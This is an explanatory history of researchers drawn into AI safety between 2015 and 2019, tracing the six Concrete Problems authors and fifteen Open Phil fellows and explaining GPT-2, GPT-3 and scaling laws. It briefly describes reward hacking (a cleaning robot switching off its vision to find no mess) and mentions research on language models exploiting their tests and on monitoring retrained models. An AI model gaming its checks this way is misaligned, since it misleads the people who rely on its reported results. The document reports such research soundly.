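# Where the machine learning researchers recruited into AI safety in 2015–2019 ended up, and what their recruitment achieved

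## Deciding who counts as recruited into safety

AI safety is research meant to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and to prevent serious harm from them. Between 2015 and 2019 a small number of researchers and engineers took it up. Most came from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, and a few came from physics or web start-ups. Some later built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT, and some founded the AI company Anthropic. Others became professors, started research organizations or worked for governments.

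The funders of this recruitment wanted to make advanced AI less dangerous. Some of the recruits also made AI more powerful, so it is unclear whether the money and effort achieved that aim. Nobody kept a register of recruits, and any answer depends on who is counted as one.

### Two communities in 2015

In 2014 almost all work on long-term AI safety was done at two small institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* roughly estimates that they spent $1.75 million between them that year, and that the field spent $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organizations had a safety programme of some kind. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025.

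Few of the people at the early institutes had worked in mainstream machine learning. Victoria Krakovna, who helped found the Future of Life Institute while a graduate student at Harvard, recalled at the panel discussion *Current Issues in AI Safety* that the institute held conferences just to get the two groups to talk. On the same panel, David Krueger, who began graduate study in machine learning in 2013, remembered asking people in the field why they did not worry about AI escaping human control. He had hoped for good reasons, but they told him they had never thought about it and that it seemed silly.

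In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky describes a milder reception in the spring of 2016, when he was planning grants for the funder Open Philanthropy. He and his colleagues spoke with 25 of the 35 AI researchers they approached. They found fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though most of the researchers had given the subject little time. A few prominent people whom Karnofsky suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so his sample probably underrepresents sceptics. His account and Krueger's agree on the main point, that hardly anyone in machine learning was working on the problem.

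### The routes in

Some researchers came into AI safety through academic grants. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Open Philanthropy, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 so that the institute could fund more proposals. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the grant competition as the field's first formal request for proposals. In a later review, Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, said the grant's main aim was to grow the field and admitted that this made success hard to assess. Universities also set up centres. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence under 2015 and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI under 2016.

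In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an agenda that people in machine learning could work on with the tools they already had. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley.

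"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain each kind. If the designer writes down the wrong goal, the robot may knock over a vase because the goal doesn't mention vases (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Sometimes the designer knows the right goal, but checking it often is impractical. The robot can't ask the owner about every object on the floor, so it has to guess what is rubbish, and keeping those guesses sound is the problem of scalable oversight. A robot with the right goal can also do damage because it hasn't learned enough. It may push a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying things out (unsafe exploration), or bring harsh factory chemicals into an office (distributional shift, a change between the conditions of training and those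 of use). The paper proposed experiments for each problem.

Amodei explained the paper two months later in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016). He had found the existing technical work scattered across fields whose researchers did not read one another's work. He found writers who warned about superhuman AI, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, interesting, but thought their ideas were too far from anything he could test. The paper also had a diplomatic purpose. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published years later, one of the paper's authors remembers talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication, and wanting credible co-authors from several institutions. He thinks that the choice of problems has not held up well, and that the paper mattered because it showed that respectable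 researchers took safety seriously.

Jobs followed at OpenAI and DeepMind. Amodei moved to OpenAI in the summer of 2016 and started a safety team, which Christiano joined. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, hired Krakovna and Jan Leike for similar work. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leike advised would-be colleagues to follow the standard academic path: a degree in computer science and mathematics, a publication, and a doctorate under an attentive supervisor. Engineers had a shorter path. 80,000 Hours' *Olsson and Ziegler ML engineering and safety* describes how Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson left doctoral programmes for engineering posts at OpenAI and Google Brain. Ziegler prepared for his interview using a list of 50 key papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

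Open Philanthropy also paid doctoral students directly. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* reports seven fellows from more than 180 applicants, and its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* lists eight from more than 175, so about one applicant in 24 succeeded across both years. Five years of support came to roughly $1.2 million for the 2018 class and $2.3 million for the 2019 class.

By the end of the period, the machine learning and AI safety communities were at least speaking at the same events. In 2019, ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, held a panel called *Research priorities in AI safety*, with Krakovna among the speakers.

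### Why a project can be both safety and capabilities work

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research is defined by its purpose, so one project can be both. Alignment research, the part of safety research concerned with getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, can also be capabilities research.

The cleaning robot is one example of the overlap between safety work and commercially useful work. Amodei pointed out to Baum that nobody would buy a robot that asks about every object it picks up, so solving scalable oversight would make the robot both safer and sellable. His other example was a speech recognizer that works well on clear American speech but badly on accented or noisy speech. Teaching it to handle accented and noisy speech removes a source of unpredictable failure and also makes it a better recognizer, which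 a company would want anyway.

The choice of who counts matters more for language models. Anthropic's founders say that they made models larger at OpenAI partly because small models were not clever enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. They also say that the safety team did the research on scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. They thought that forecasts of AI progress would make others take safety seriously.

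These are recollections by people whose company rests on the idea that safety and scale go together, so they have an interest in remembering it that way. Even if they are entirely right about their motives, a larger model can still do more, whatever its builders wanted it for. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the founders list both GPT-3 and *Concrete Problems* as the work of a single team. Assessors who put each project in a single category will misjudge such a team in whichever direction they lean.

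### Motive, job title and output

One can judge whether someone was recruited into safety by their stated motive, their job title or the research they produced. For many people, all three criteria lead to the same answer. Leike, for example, had a safety job, published safety research and said that safety was why he was there. Three other cases are harder to classify.

Tom Brown spent eight years building web start-ups before he went to OpenAI. The speakers aren't named in the transcript of the Anthropic conversation, but one founder's story fits only Brown. In it, he recalls asking advisers in 2016 how he could help with AI safety when he was not great at mathematics. Some thought he would need to be very good at decision theory, and others doubted that powerful AI was coming. People at OpenAI told him he could help by doing engineering, which led him to join.

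This is a clear statement of motive, made long after the event. Nearer the time, Brown wrote in *How I made the switch to AI research*, for South Park Commons, a club for people changing careers, that he had wanted to help with AI research. He did not mention safety there, but the version on his personal blog, *How I made the switch to AI Research*, also recommends an AI safety syllabus. This is a small piece of evidence, but he had no company to defend when he added it, and it fits his later account. His research fits too. 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) lists him as a co-author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers. Brown therefore counts as recruited into safety, although a search for people with "safety" in their job title could easily have missed him.

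Schulman presents the opposite difficulty, because he passes on output but little else suggests that he changed direction. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016, but the paper's organizers were looking for credible names. Nobody recruited him to OpenAI, which he had helped to found in 2015. In an interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley about the origins of ChatGPT, he described the OpenAI safety team as colleagues whose method he later applied. He took up safety work in the literal sense that he co-wrote a safety paper, but that is thin evidence for counting him as recruited, so a careful count should give its result both with and without him.

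Jared Kaplan had been a physics professor for about six years when he turned to AI. Asked why, he told his fellow founders that he was bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. He was presumably half joking, but Amodei's account doesn't mention safety either. Amodei said he kept showing Kaplan what AI models could do until Kaplan agreed that they were very general. *Concrete Problems* thanks Kaplan for discussions, which shows that he knew something about AI safety in 2016 but little else. His own work was on scaling laws. If the safety team did that research, he could count as a safety recruit because of his association with the team, although the work was capabilities research if judged by its main effect.

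Kaplan is best classified as someone recruited by a member of the cohort, Amodei. This excludes him from the count of people drawn in by safety but still treats his work as a possible consequence of recruiting Amodei. That link is uncertain because the two had been friends since they were postdoctoral researchers, and Amodei could have shown him the same results while working at Google.

The workable rule is to count anyone who took up safety research between 2015 and 2019, or who joined a laboratory largely because of safety concerns, and to record which criterion each person met. Job titles are only a clue. In 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, Olsson warned engineers in 2018 that some relevant research teams did not think of themselves as safety teams. Public appearances are even weaker evidence. Ian Goodfellow, a well-known machine learning researcher, sat on the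 2019 panel with Krakovna, but that does not show that he had changed fields.

### Famous names and complete lists

The most common mistake in histories of this kind is to start with people who became famous and work backwards. Anyone who begins with Anthropic's founders will conclude that recruitment into safety leads to large language models and new companies, because those are what made the founders famous. Suppose that, of 100 recruits, 10 built celebrated systems and 90 did quieter work or left. A historian who studied only the 10 would conclude that every recruit changed the course of AI, when only one in ten did. This selection bias exaggerates both the credit and the blame due to the recruiters, since they can be praised or faulted for a famous product.

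The remedy is a complete list of names, fixed at one date before anyone could know how the careers would turn out, from which nobody is dropped for being obscure. The University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* records one such name from the 2018 fellowship. A list of the whole class has to include Fong, while a history built from newspaper coverage of GPT-3 would have no reason to.

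Two complete lists suit the period well. *Concrete Problems* has six authors, and Open Philanthropy chose 15 doctoral fellows in 2018 and 2019, which makes 21 people to trace. For the laboratories, the equivalent is a list of everyone on a team at a fixed date, with a later check on each member. Both existing lists omit Brown, Ziegler, Olsson, Leike and Krakovna, so they miss the engineers' route altogether. Open Philanthropy also picked students who were already excelling, many of whom would probably have done well without the fellowship. The rejected applicants would make a natural comparison group, but the fellowship announcements give only their number.

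Public records answer some questions about these people much better than others. An author list shows who signed a paper and when, but not who did the work, and even the affiliations can mislead. *Concrete Problems* lists Christiano at Berkeley, and only the acknowledgements add that a Future of Life Institute grant supported him and that he did a minority of his work as a contractor, partly at OpenAI. Staff pages give a person's title, but organizations overwrite old versions of the pages.

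The best evidence of people's motives is what they said at the time, before their careers gave them something to justify. In a 2016 interview, Amodei traced his interest in safety to more ordinary problems than a later history of Anthropic might suggest. He cited speech recognizers that failed on unfamiliar voices and a Google photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas, and added that the stakes would rise as systems grew more powerful.

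For the fellows, even evidence from the time calls for caution. Open Philanthropy chose them partly for their interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research, so the prospect of five years of funding gave any applicant who read the criteria a reason to profess that interest. Oxford's announcement about Fong repeats the funder's criteria almost word for word, so it isn't independent evidence of Fong's interest.

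## Following complete lists of names: six authors and fifteen doctoral fellows

The 21 people on the two complete lists got onto them in different ways. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, who had already decided to write about safety. The 15 Open Phil fellows only had to persuade a funder that they cared about AI's long-term effects, so the two lists need to be examined separately before anyone combines them.

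### What the fellowship asked of its fellows

According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which kinds of research would be most valuable, share ideas with like-minded students and professors, and then act in whatever way they thought most likely to improve the outcome of progress in AI. The funder did not require anyone to do safety research, and it planned one or two gatherings a year.

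Because of the omission, a fellow who concluded that more capable systems would do the most good could build them and still be within the terms of the award. Open Philanthropy itself told the 2018 class that AI would most likely bring large improvements in human well-being, though with significant risks. Judging the fellowship by whether it produced safety researchers therefore holds it to a stricter standard than its own.

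Open Philanthropy estimates the 2018 class at $1,245,000. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* gives $1,135,000 on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Future tuition fees and exchange rates could change both estimates, so one may be older than the other. Adding $2,325,000 for the 2019 class gives about $3.5 million for 15 people, or somewhat over $230,000 each. The fellowship supported another 25 students in its 2020, 2021 and 2022 classes, which fall outside the period.

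Many of the fellows were working on safety-related subjects before they received any of this money. The profiles of nine of the 15 describe work on making systems safe, robust, reliable, interpretable or aligned with human values. Felix Berkenkamp wanted robots to learn in uncertain surroundings with theoretical guarantees of safety. Smitha Milli studied how a system can learn what people want when they behave irrationally. The other six are Chris Maddison, Jon Gauthier, Michael Janner, Noam Brown, Aidan Gomez and Max Simchowitz. Three of the seven fellows in 2018 had a safety-related subject, as did six of the eight in 2019, although some of the profiles could be read either way. Siddharth Karamcheti, for example, was mainly interested in language understanding but wanted to build agents that act safely around people.

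### The six authors

Four of the six authors are easy to trace. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, Jacob Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley, and Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board when Patel interviewed him in November 2026 (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

John Schulman changed employer twice in about six months. At OpenAI, which he had co-founded, he led the creation of ChatGPT, and from 2022 he jointly headed the team that turned newly trained models into the versions customers used, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, saying publicly that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup after brief stint*). He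 added that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and described the company's leaders as very committed to that research.

At Anthropic he worked on aligning language models. He was particularly interested in scalable oversight, one of the problems in the paper he had co-written eight years earlier. He left after five months. Nobody has publicly said why, and Goldman could not find out. He then joined the start-up that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, was setting up and later named Thinking Machines Lab.

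Schulman's job needed checking again in 2026, because in January a group of important employees left Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI, as Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*. Schulman was still there in September, when Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, introduced him as the company's chief scientist. The company's first product, Tinker, lets researchers adapt existing models, and Schulman has said that the company planned to release its own models in 2026, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. He is therefore tentatively classified as doing capabilities research, since chief scientists can also do safety research and his title alone doesn't show how he spends his time.

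Schulman's later record weakens the doubt about how much his signature on *Concrete Problems* meant. He and Steinhardt both signed a successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a new roadmap for the field. It covers making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering systems and reducing the dangers of deployment. Counting his move to Anthropic, he chose to put his name or his time into safety three times in eight years. How he is classified depends heavily on the date of the check. He would have counted as a builder of ChatGPT in 2023, as an alignment researcher in December 2024, and as chief scientist of a company that makes models in September 2026.

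A history of famous names would leave out the sixth author, Dan Mané. A Protocol Labs staff profile, *Dandelion Mane*, describes a software engineer who joined Google Brain to do work combining data visualization and machine learning, then moved to Protocol Labs to build SourceCred, an attempt to measure people's contributions to open-source software so that projects could reward them. The surname and employer suggest that this is the same person. Mané's GitHub profile supports the match, as it features both SourceCred and TensorBoard, the visualization tool for Google's machine learning software.

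The Protocol Labs profile is undated, but by May 2019 Mané was publishing notebooks about SourceCred on Observable, a site for sharing data analysis. One of the six had therefore left AI safety, and apparently AI research, within three years of the paper. A funder counting safety researchers would count this as a departure, even though working on the economics of open-source software is a good use of a career. What Mané does in 2026 is unknown.

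### Three fellows who went different ways

Noam Brown's work has probably done more than any other fellow's to make AI systems more capable. When he won the fellowship in 2018, he was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, applying game theory to situations where players cannot see everything. He had already helped create Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. In a Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) recalled that an earlier program from his group lost to four leading players in 2015, by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per 100 hands over 80,000 hands.

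In the same lecture, Brown moved from poker to reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Brown argued that developers had spent fast-growing sums on training, while an ordinary ChatGPT answer cost less than a penny to produce, so they could use far more computation on each answer. Brown was one of the main contributors to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and shared the credit at its launch. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* describes how DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind soon followed.

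By September 2026 Brown was working at OpenAI on systems of many cooperating agents. He told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that models do better on almost any test of reasoning the longer they think, but that nobody wants to wait three years for a reply. Sharing the work among agents is faster but less efficient, because no single agent has all the information. A week earlier OpenAI had announced that 10,000 agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics questions, in 88 hours. Brown had also told The Information that he would choose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

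This is capabilities research by any reasonable definition. But the fellowship required an interest in the long-term effects of AI, and Brown may well have had that interest throughout. In the same conversation, he and Patel discussed how anyone could tell that models are aligned before letting them build their successors.

Aidan Gomez's case is simpler because the funder knew what research it was funding. His 2019 profile describes work on scaling single neural networks "towards trillions of parameters", the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced that year, had 1.5 billion, so he was aiming at networks hundreds of times larger. He and seven others had also written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design used in GPT-2 and its successors. The profile does mention his ethical outlook, a humanist view of the uses of machine learning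 and their risks. In 2019 he co-founded Cohere, which builds language models and sells them to businesses.

Gomez was already working on larger models when he applied, as Open Philanthropy said in its announcement, and he went on doing so. It would therefore be wrong to describe him as a safety researcher who defected to industry. Perhaps the funder hoped that someone likely to build such models would do so more carefully after spending time among people who worried about them. That would be a sensible aim for a fellowship with a broad mandate, but a table of job titles can't show whether it succeeded.

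Aditi Raghunathan's career is the clearest example of what a funder of safety research would want. In 2018 she was a second-year student at Stanford who wanted machine learning systems to be provably reliable and fair, especially when an adversary is trying to fool them. She finished her doctorate in 2021, did postdoctoral research at Berkeley and became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon (Schmidt Sciences, *Aditi Raghunathan*). She still studies robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when conditions differ from those it was trained in. In a 2025 Schmidt Sciences profile, she said that models make many failures worse by finding shortcuts through their tasks.

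Most of even Aditi Raghunathan's work fits safety research, but a strict assessor could reasonably call it general academic machine learning. ML Anthology's publication catalogue, *Raghunathan, Aditi*, lists three of her papers from the 2026 ICLR conference. One measures how readily language models exploit the tests meant to check their work, a modern form of the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a cleaning robot. Another is about monitoring and controlling models retrained for a new purpose. The third is about getting better results from the computation a model uses while answering, which is Brown's subject. In a talk at Princeton University, she also proposed changes to how language models learn, to make their output more original.

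### Where the 21 people ended up

The table classifies each person by the main work of their latest dated position. If that is the student position they held when they received the award, they count as unknown, which does not suggest that they left research.

| Person | Work when listed | Latest dated position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authors, 2016** | | | |
| Dario Amodei | Research at Google Brain | Chief executive, Anthropic (2026) | Capabilities research, borderline |
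| Chris Olah | Research at Google Brain | Co-founder, Anthropic (2021) | Safety research |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Research at Stanford | Professor, Berkeley (2021) | Safety research |
| Paul Christiano | Research at Berkeley | Head, Alignment Research Center (November 2026) | Safety research |
| John Schulman | Research at OpenAI | Chief scientist, Thinking Machines (September 2026) | Capabilities research, borderline |
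| Dan Mané | Engineering at Google Brain | SourceCred (2019) | Left the field |
| **Fellows, 2018** | | | |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Reliability and fairness | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon (2025) | Safety research, borderline |
| Chris Maddison | Inference and optimization | Doctoral student, Oxford, and researcher, DeepMind (2018) | Unknown |
| Felix Berkenkamp | Safe learning for robots | Doctoral student, ETH Zurich (2018) | Unknown |
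| Jon Gauthier | Language understanding | Doctoral student, MIT (2018) | Unknown |
| Michael Janner | Flexible problem-solving | Incoming doctoral student, Berkeley (2018) | Unknown |
| Noam Brown | Game theory and poker | Researcher, OpenAI (September 2026) | Capabilities research |
| Ruth Fong | Explaining neural networks | Doctoral student, Oxford (2018) | Unknown |
| **Fellows, 2019** | | | |
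| Aidan Gomez | Scaling neural networks | Co-founder, Cohere (2019) | Capabilities research |
| Andrew Ilyas | Robust and reliable learning | Doctoral student, MIT (2019) | Unknown |
| Julius Adebayo | Robustness, privacy and bias | Doctoral student, MIT (2019) | Unknown |
| Lydia T. Liu | Reliability and social impact | Doctoral student, Berkeley (2019) | Unknown |
| Max Simchowitz | Decisions over time | Doctoral student, Berkeley (2019) | Unknown |
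| Pratyusha Kalluri | Interpretability and reasoning | Doctoral student, Stanford (2019) | Unknown |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | Language and safe collaboration | Incoming doctoral student, Stanford (2019) | Unknown |
| Smitha Milli | Value-aligned systems | Doctoral student, Berkeley (2019) | Unknown |

The table lists Amodei under capabilities research because that category is defined by the work's main effect, and he runs Anthropic, which builds and sells some of the most capable models in the world. This will annoy some readers, since Anthropic also does a great deal of safety research and its founders say that safety is the reason it exists. Olah has a different label at the same company because his own subject is interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings.

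Of the six authors, three ended up in safety research, two ended up in capabilities research and one left. Of the 15 fellows, one ended up in safety research and two in capabilities research, and the outcomes of the other 12 are unknown. No one is listed under other academic work, almost certainly because the people who belong there are among those 12.

### How the shares change with the labels

The unknown cases have to stay in the total. Without them, four of nine people, or 44%, do safety research, but that figure brings back the bias that complete lists are meant to remove. Brown, who helped to build a famous model, and Gomez, who helped to build a well-known company, are easier to trace than a fellow who finished a thesis on reliable learning.

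The share doing safety research across both lists would be 76% (16 of 21) if all 12 were doing it, and 19% (four of 21) if none were. It is more useful to assume that each of the 12 stayed with the subject in his or her profile. The share then depends on how broadly one defines safety. Eight of the 12 had a safety-related subject in the broad sense, but only three of the profiles (Berkenkamp's, Karamcheti's and Milli's) mention acting safely, safety guarantees or alignment with human values.

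| Classification | Safety | Capabilities | Other academic | Left the field | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels as in the table above | 4 (19%) | 4 (19%) | 0 | 1 (5%) | 12 (57%) |
| Amodei moved to safety | 5 (24%) | 3 (14%) | 0 | 1 (5%) | 12 (57%) |
| Amodei and Schulman moved to safety | 6 (29%) | 2 (10%) | 0 | 1 (5%) | 12 (57%) |
| Raghunathan moved to other academic work | 3 (14%) | 4 (19%) | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) | 12 (57%) |
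| Unknown fellows kept their subjects, broad definition | 12 (57%) | 4 (19%) | 4 (19%) | 1 (5%) | 0 |
| Unknown fellows kept their subjects, narrow definition | 7 (33%) | 4 (19%) | 9 (43%) | 1 (5%) | 0 |

Reclassifying one person changes a category's share of the whole group by about five percentage points. Reclassifying Amodei alone to safety turns an even split between safety and capabilities into a lead for safety. Among the six authors, each person accounts for 17 points, so safety's share rises from 50% to 67% if Amodei is reclassified and to 83% if Schulman is too. If Schulman is instead left out, on the grounds that nobody recruited him, safety has three of five, or 60%.

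The definition of safety research affects the result more than any individual does. Five of the 12 unknown fellows count as safety researchers only if robustness, fairness and interpretability are included, a difference of 24 points. A good argument for the broad definition is that *Concrete Problems* itself included failures under changed conditions. The argument against it is that many people in machine learning worked on reliability with no thought of advanced AI, so including them all would credit recruitment with work that was going on anyway. The assumption that nobody changed subject is also doubtful, since doctoral students often do. The last two rows show the effect of the definition and are not meant as estimates.

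### Why the shares don't show what the money caused

None of these figures measures the fellowship's effect. The list of six authors could not, because it dates from two years before the first fellowship. Amodei, one of the six, was also one of the recruiters.

Open Philanthropy did fund the fellows, but several already had distinctions when it chose them, and researchers with such records tend to find support somewhere. Maddison and Brown had each won a best paper award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main conferences, and Maddison was a founding member of the project that produced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Liu and Simchowitz had both won the equivalent award in 2018 at ICML, another leading conference, and Liu also held a Microsoft fellowship.

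The fellows' research subjects raise the same problem. If nine of the 15 were working on something related to safety when they applied, then finding nine of 15 doing so in 2026 would be consistent either with the fellowship having changed nobody's direction or with it having kept several people in the subject who would otherwise have left.

Raghunathan illustrates the difficulty. She worked on reliability before the award and still does. She also had a Google doctoral fellowship, and ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan* lists Schmidt Futures, Apple, Google and Open Philanthropy as funders of her group at Carnegie Mellon. Her career would probably have gone much the same way without the 2018 award, although it may have given her more freedom to choose problems or introduced her to people who took advanced AI seriously. The same doubt weakens any criticism of Brown's fellowship for helping to produce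 reasoning models. He had beaten the poker professionals before it began, and it is hard to believe that he would have stopped there without a stipend.

For the same reason, a cost per safety researcher calculated from these lists would be meaningless. Dividing roughly $3.5 million by the one fellow with a confirmed safety outcome gives $3.5 million each. Dividing it by the nine who would count under the broad definition, if none of them changed subject, gives about $390,000. Both figures assume that every safety researcher among the fellows would have done something else without the money. If only one of the nine would have, the cost per additional researcher is again $3.5 million. If none would have, the fellowship added no safety researchers, whatever its effect on the fellows' work or the community around them.

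## Establishing what they contributed to GPT-2, GPT-3 and scaling laws

Dario Amodei is the only one of the 21 people on the two lists who co-wrote the papers on GPT-2, GPT-3 and scaling laws. Yet people who credit or blame safety recruits for the rise of large language models usually have these three papers in mind. The papers have 32 authors in total, more than half of whom had no known connection with AI safety. Judging the cohort's share of the work requires looking at what each person did and why.

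### Why safety researchers wanted larger models

In 2017 a team under Amodei at OpenAI used human preferences to teach a simulated figure to do backflips, an early use of the method now called RLHF. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, that Amodei wanted to try the method on a more realistic task. Language was a natural choice because people can explain in words what they want. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher with no background in safety, had recently built a language model called GPT-1, but it was too weak for this. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

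Amodei said this before Anthropic existed, so it is better evidence of motive than the founders' later recollections, but he was explaining a decision he had already made.

In Hao's account, Amodei's group and Radford then began working together. Radford gathered a larger and more varied collection of text, and Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of increasingly large models on it, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The results convinced many skeptics at OpenAI that language models were promising. Amodei came to think that scaling them up might be the fastest way to artificial general intelligence, though probably not sufficient by itself.

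If that was right, larger models would also be more dangerous, and OpenAI had already warned the public about GPT-2. Hao reports that Amodei nonetheless argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and then hold the result back. A longer lead over competitors would, in principle, leave time for safety work before anyone else had a similar model.

Microsoft was about to supply a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best training chips available, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once on a single model. At the time, doctoral students at leading universities felt lucky to have ten. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some argued that growing the models gradually would be more scientific and predictable. OpenAI's leaders backed Amodei for different reasons. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's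 profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the biggest bet available. OpenAI soon promoted Amodei to vice president of research.

The weak point of the argument is that a lead lasts only while competitors don't know how to follow. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper in May, and soon afterwards released its first commercial product, which gave customers access to its models (OpenAI, 2020). The safety team could use its forecasts to win others over to safety only if OpenAI published them. But a government that reads such a forecast may start to worry about large models, while a rival company that reads it may decide to build one, and the team does not seem to have found a way round this.

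### What the scaling laws predict

Scaling laws predict a language model's error, called the loss. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. If the probability a model typically gives the right token rises from 10% to 20%, its loss falls from about 2.3 to about 1.6.

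Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that the loss fell as a power of each of three quantities: the number of parameters (N), the number of tokens of training data (D) and the amount of computation (C). For parameters the formula is

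loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

and the other two have the same form, with different constants. A power law of this kind means that multiplying a resource by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage, however large the model already is.

| Resource | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after multiplying it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower |
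| Training data | 0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower |
| Computation | 0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower |

Each row holds only if the other resources are not limiting the model's performance. The row for computation also requires the builders to divide computation well between a larger model and longer training. The network's design mattered surprisingly little. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer GPT-2.

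GPT-3 is a good test of what the formula was worth to OpenAI. Its 175 billion parameters are about 117 times GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and 117 to the power of −0.076 is about 0.70. The law therefore predicts a loss about 30% lower, provided that nothing else limits training. In absolute terms the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.60, so the probability that the model typically gives to the right token doubles from 10% to 20%. (The constants depend on how the researchers split text into tokens, so the percentages are more meaningful than the absolute values.)

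Computation did limit training. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second. The computation law gives a loss of about 1.76 for that much computation, so GPT-3 could not have reached the 1.60 that its size alone implied. Kaplan and colleagues had also tested no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the parameter law to GPT-3 meant extrapolating by a factor of more than 100.

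A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in what a model can do. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 answered about 4% of questions correctly. GPT-3 answered about 15% when it saw only the question and 30% when the prompt also contained worked examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) focused on this second method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. A user puts examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and the model attempts the next one without further training. The researchers found that larger models gained more from the examples. OpenAI could not have used the scaling law to predict which abilities would appear, only that the loss would probably keep falling. That prediction was still very useful to a company deciding whether to commit 10,000 chips to one model.

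### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended how to divide additional computation between model size and training data, but this advice has since been superseded. They calculated that the best model size grows as computation to the power of 0.73, and the best amount of data only as computation to the power of 0.27. By this calculation, a company with ten times the computation should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on about 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's decision to make GPT-3 very large and train it on 300 billion tokens fits this advice.

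Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis at DeepMind with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They described the loss as a sum of three terms:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

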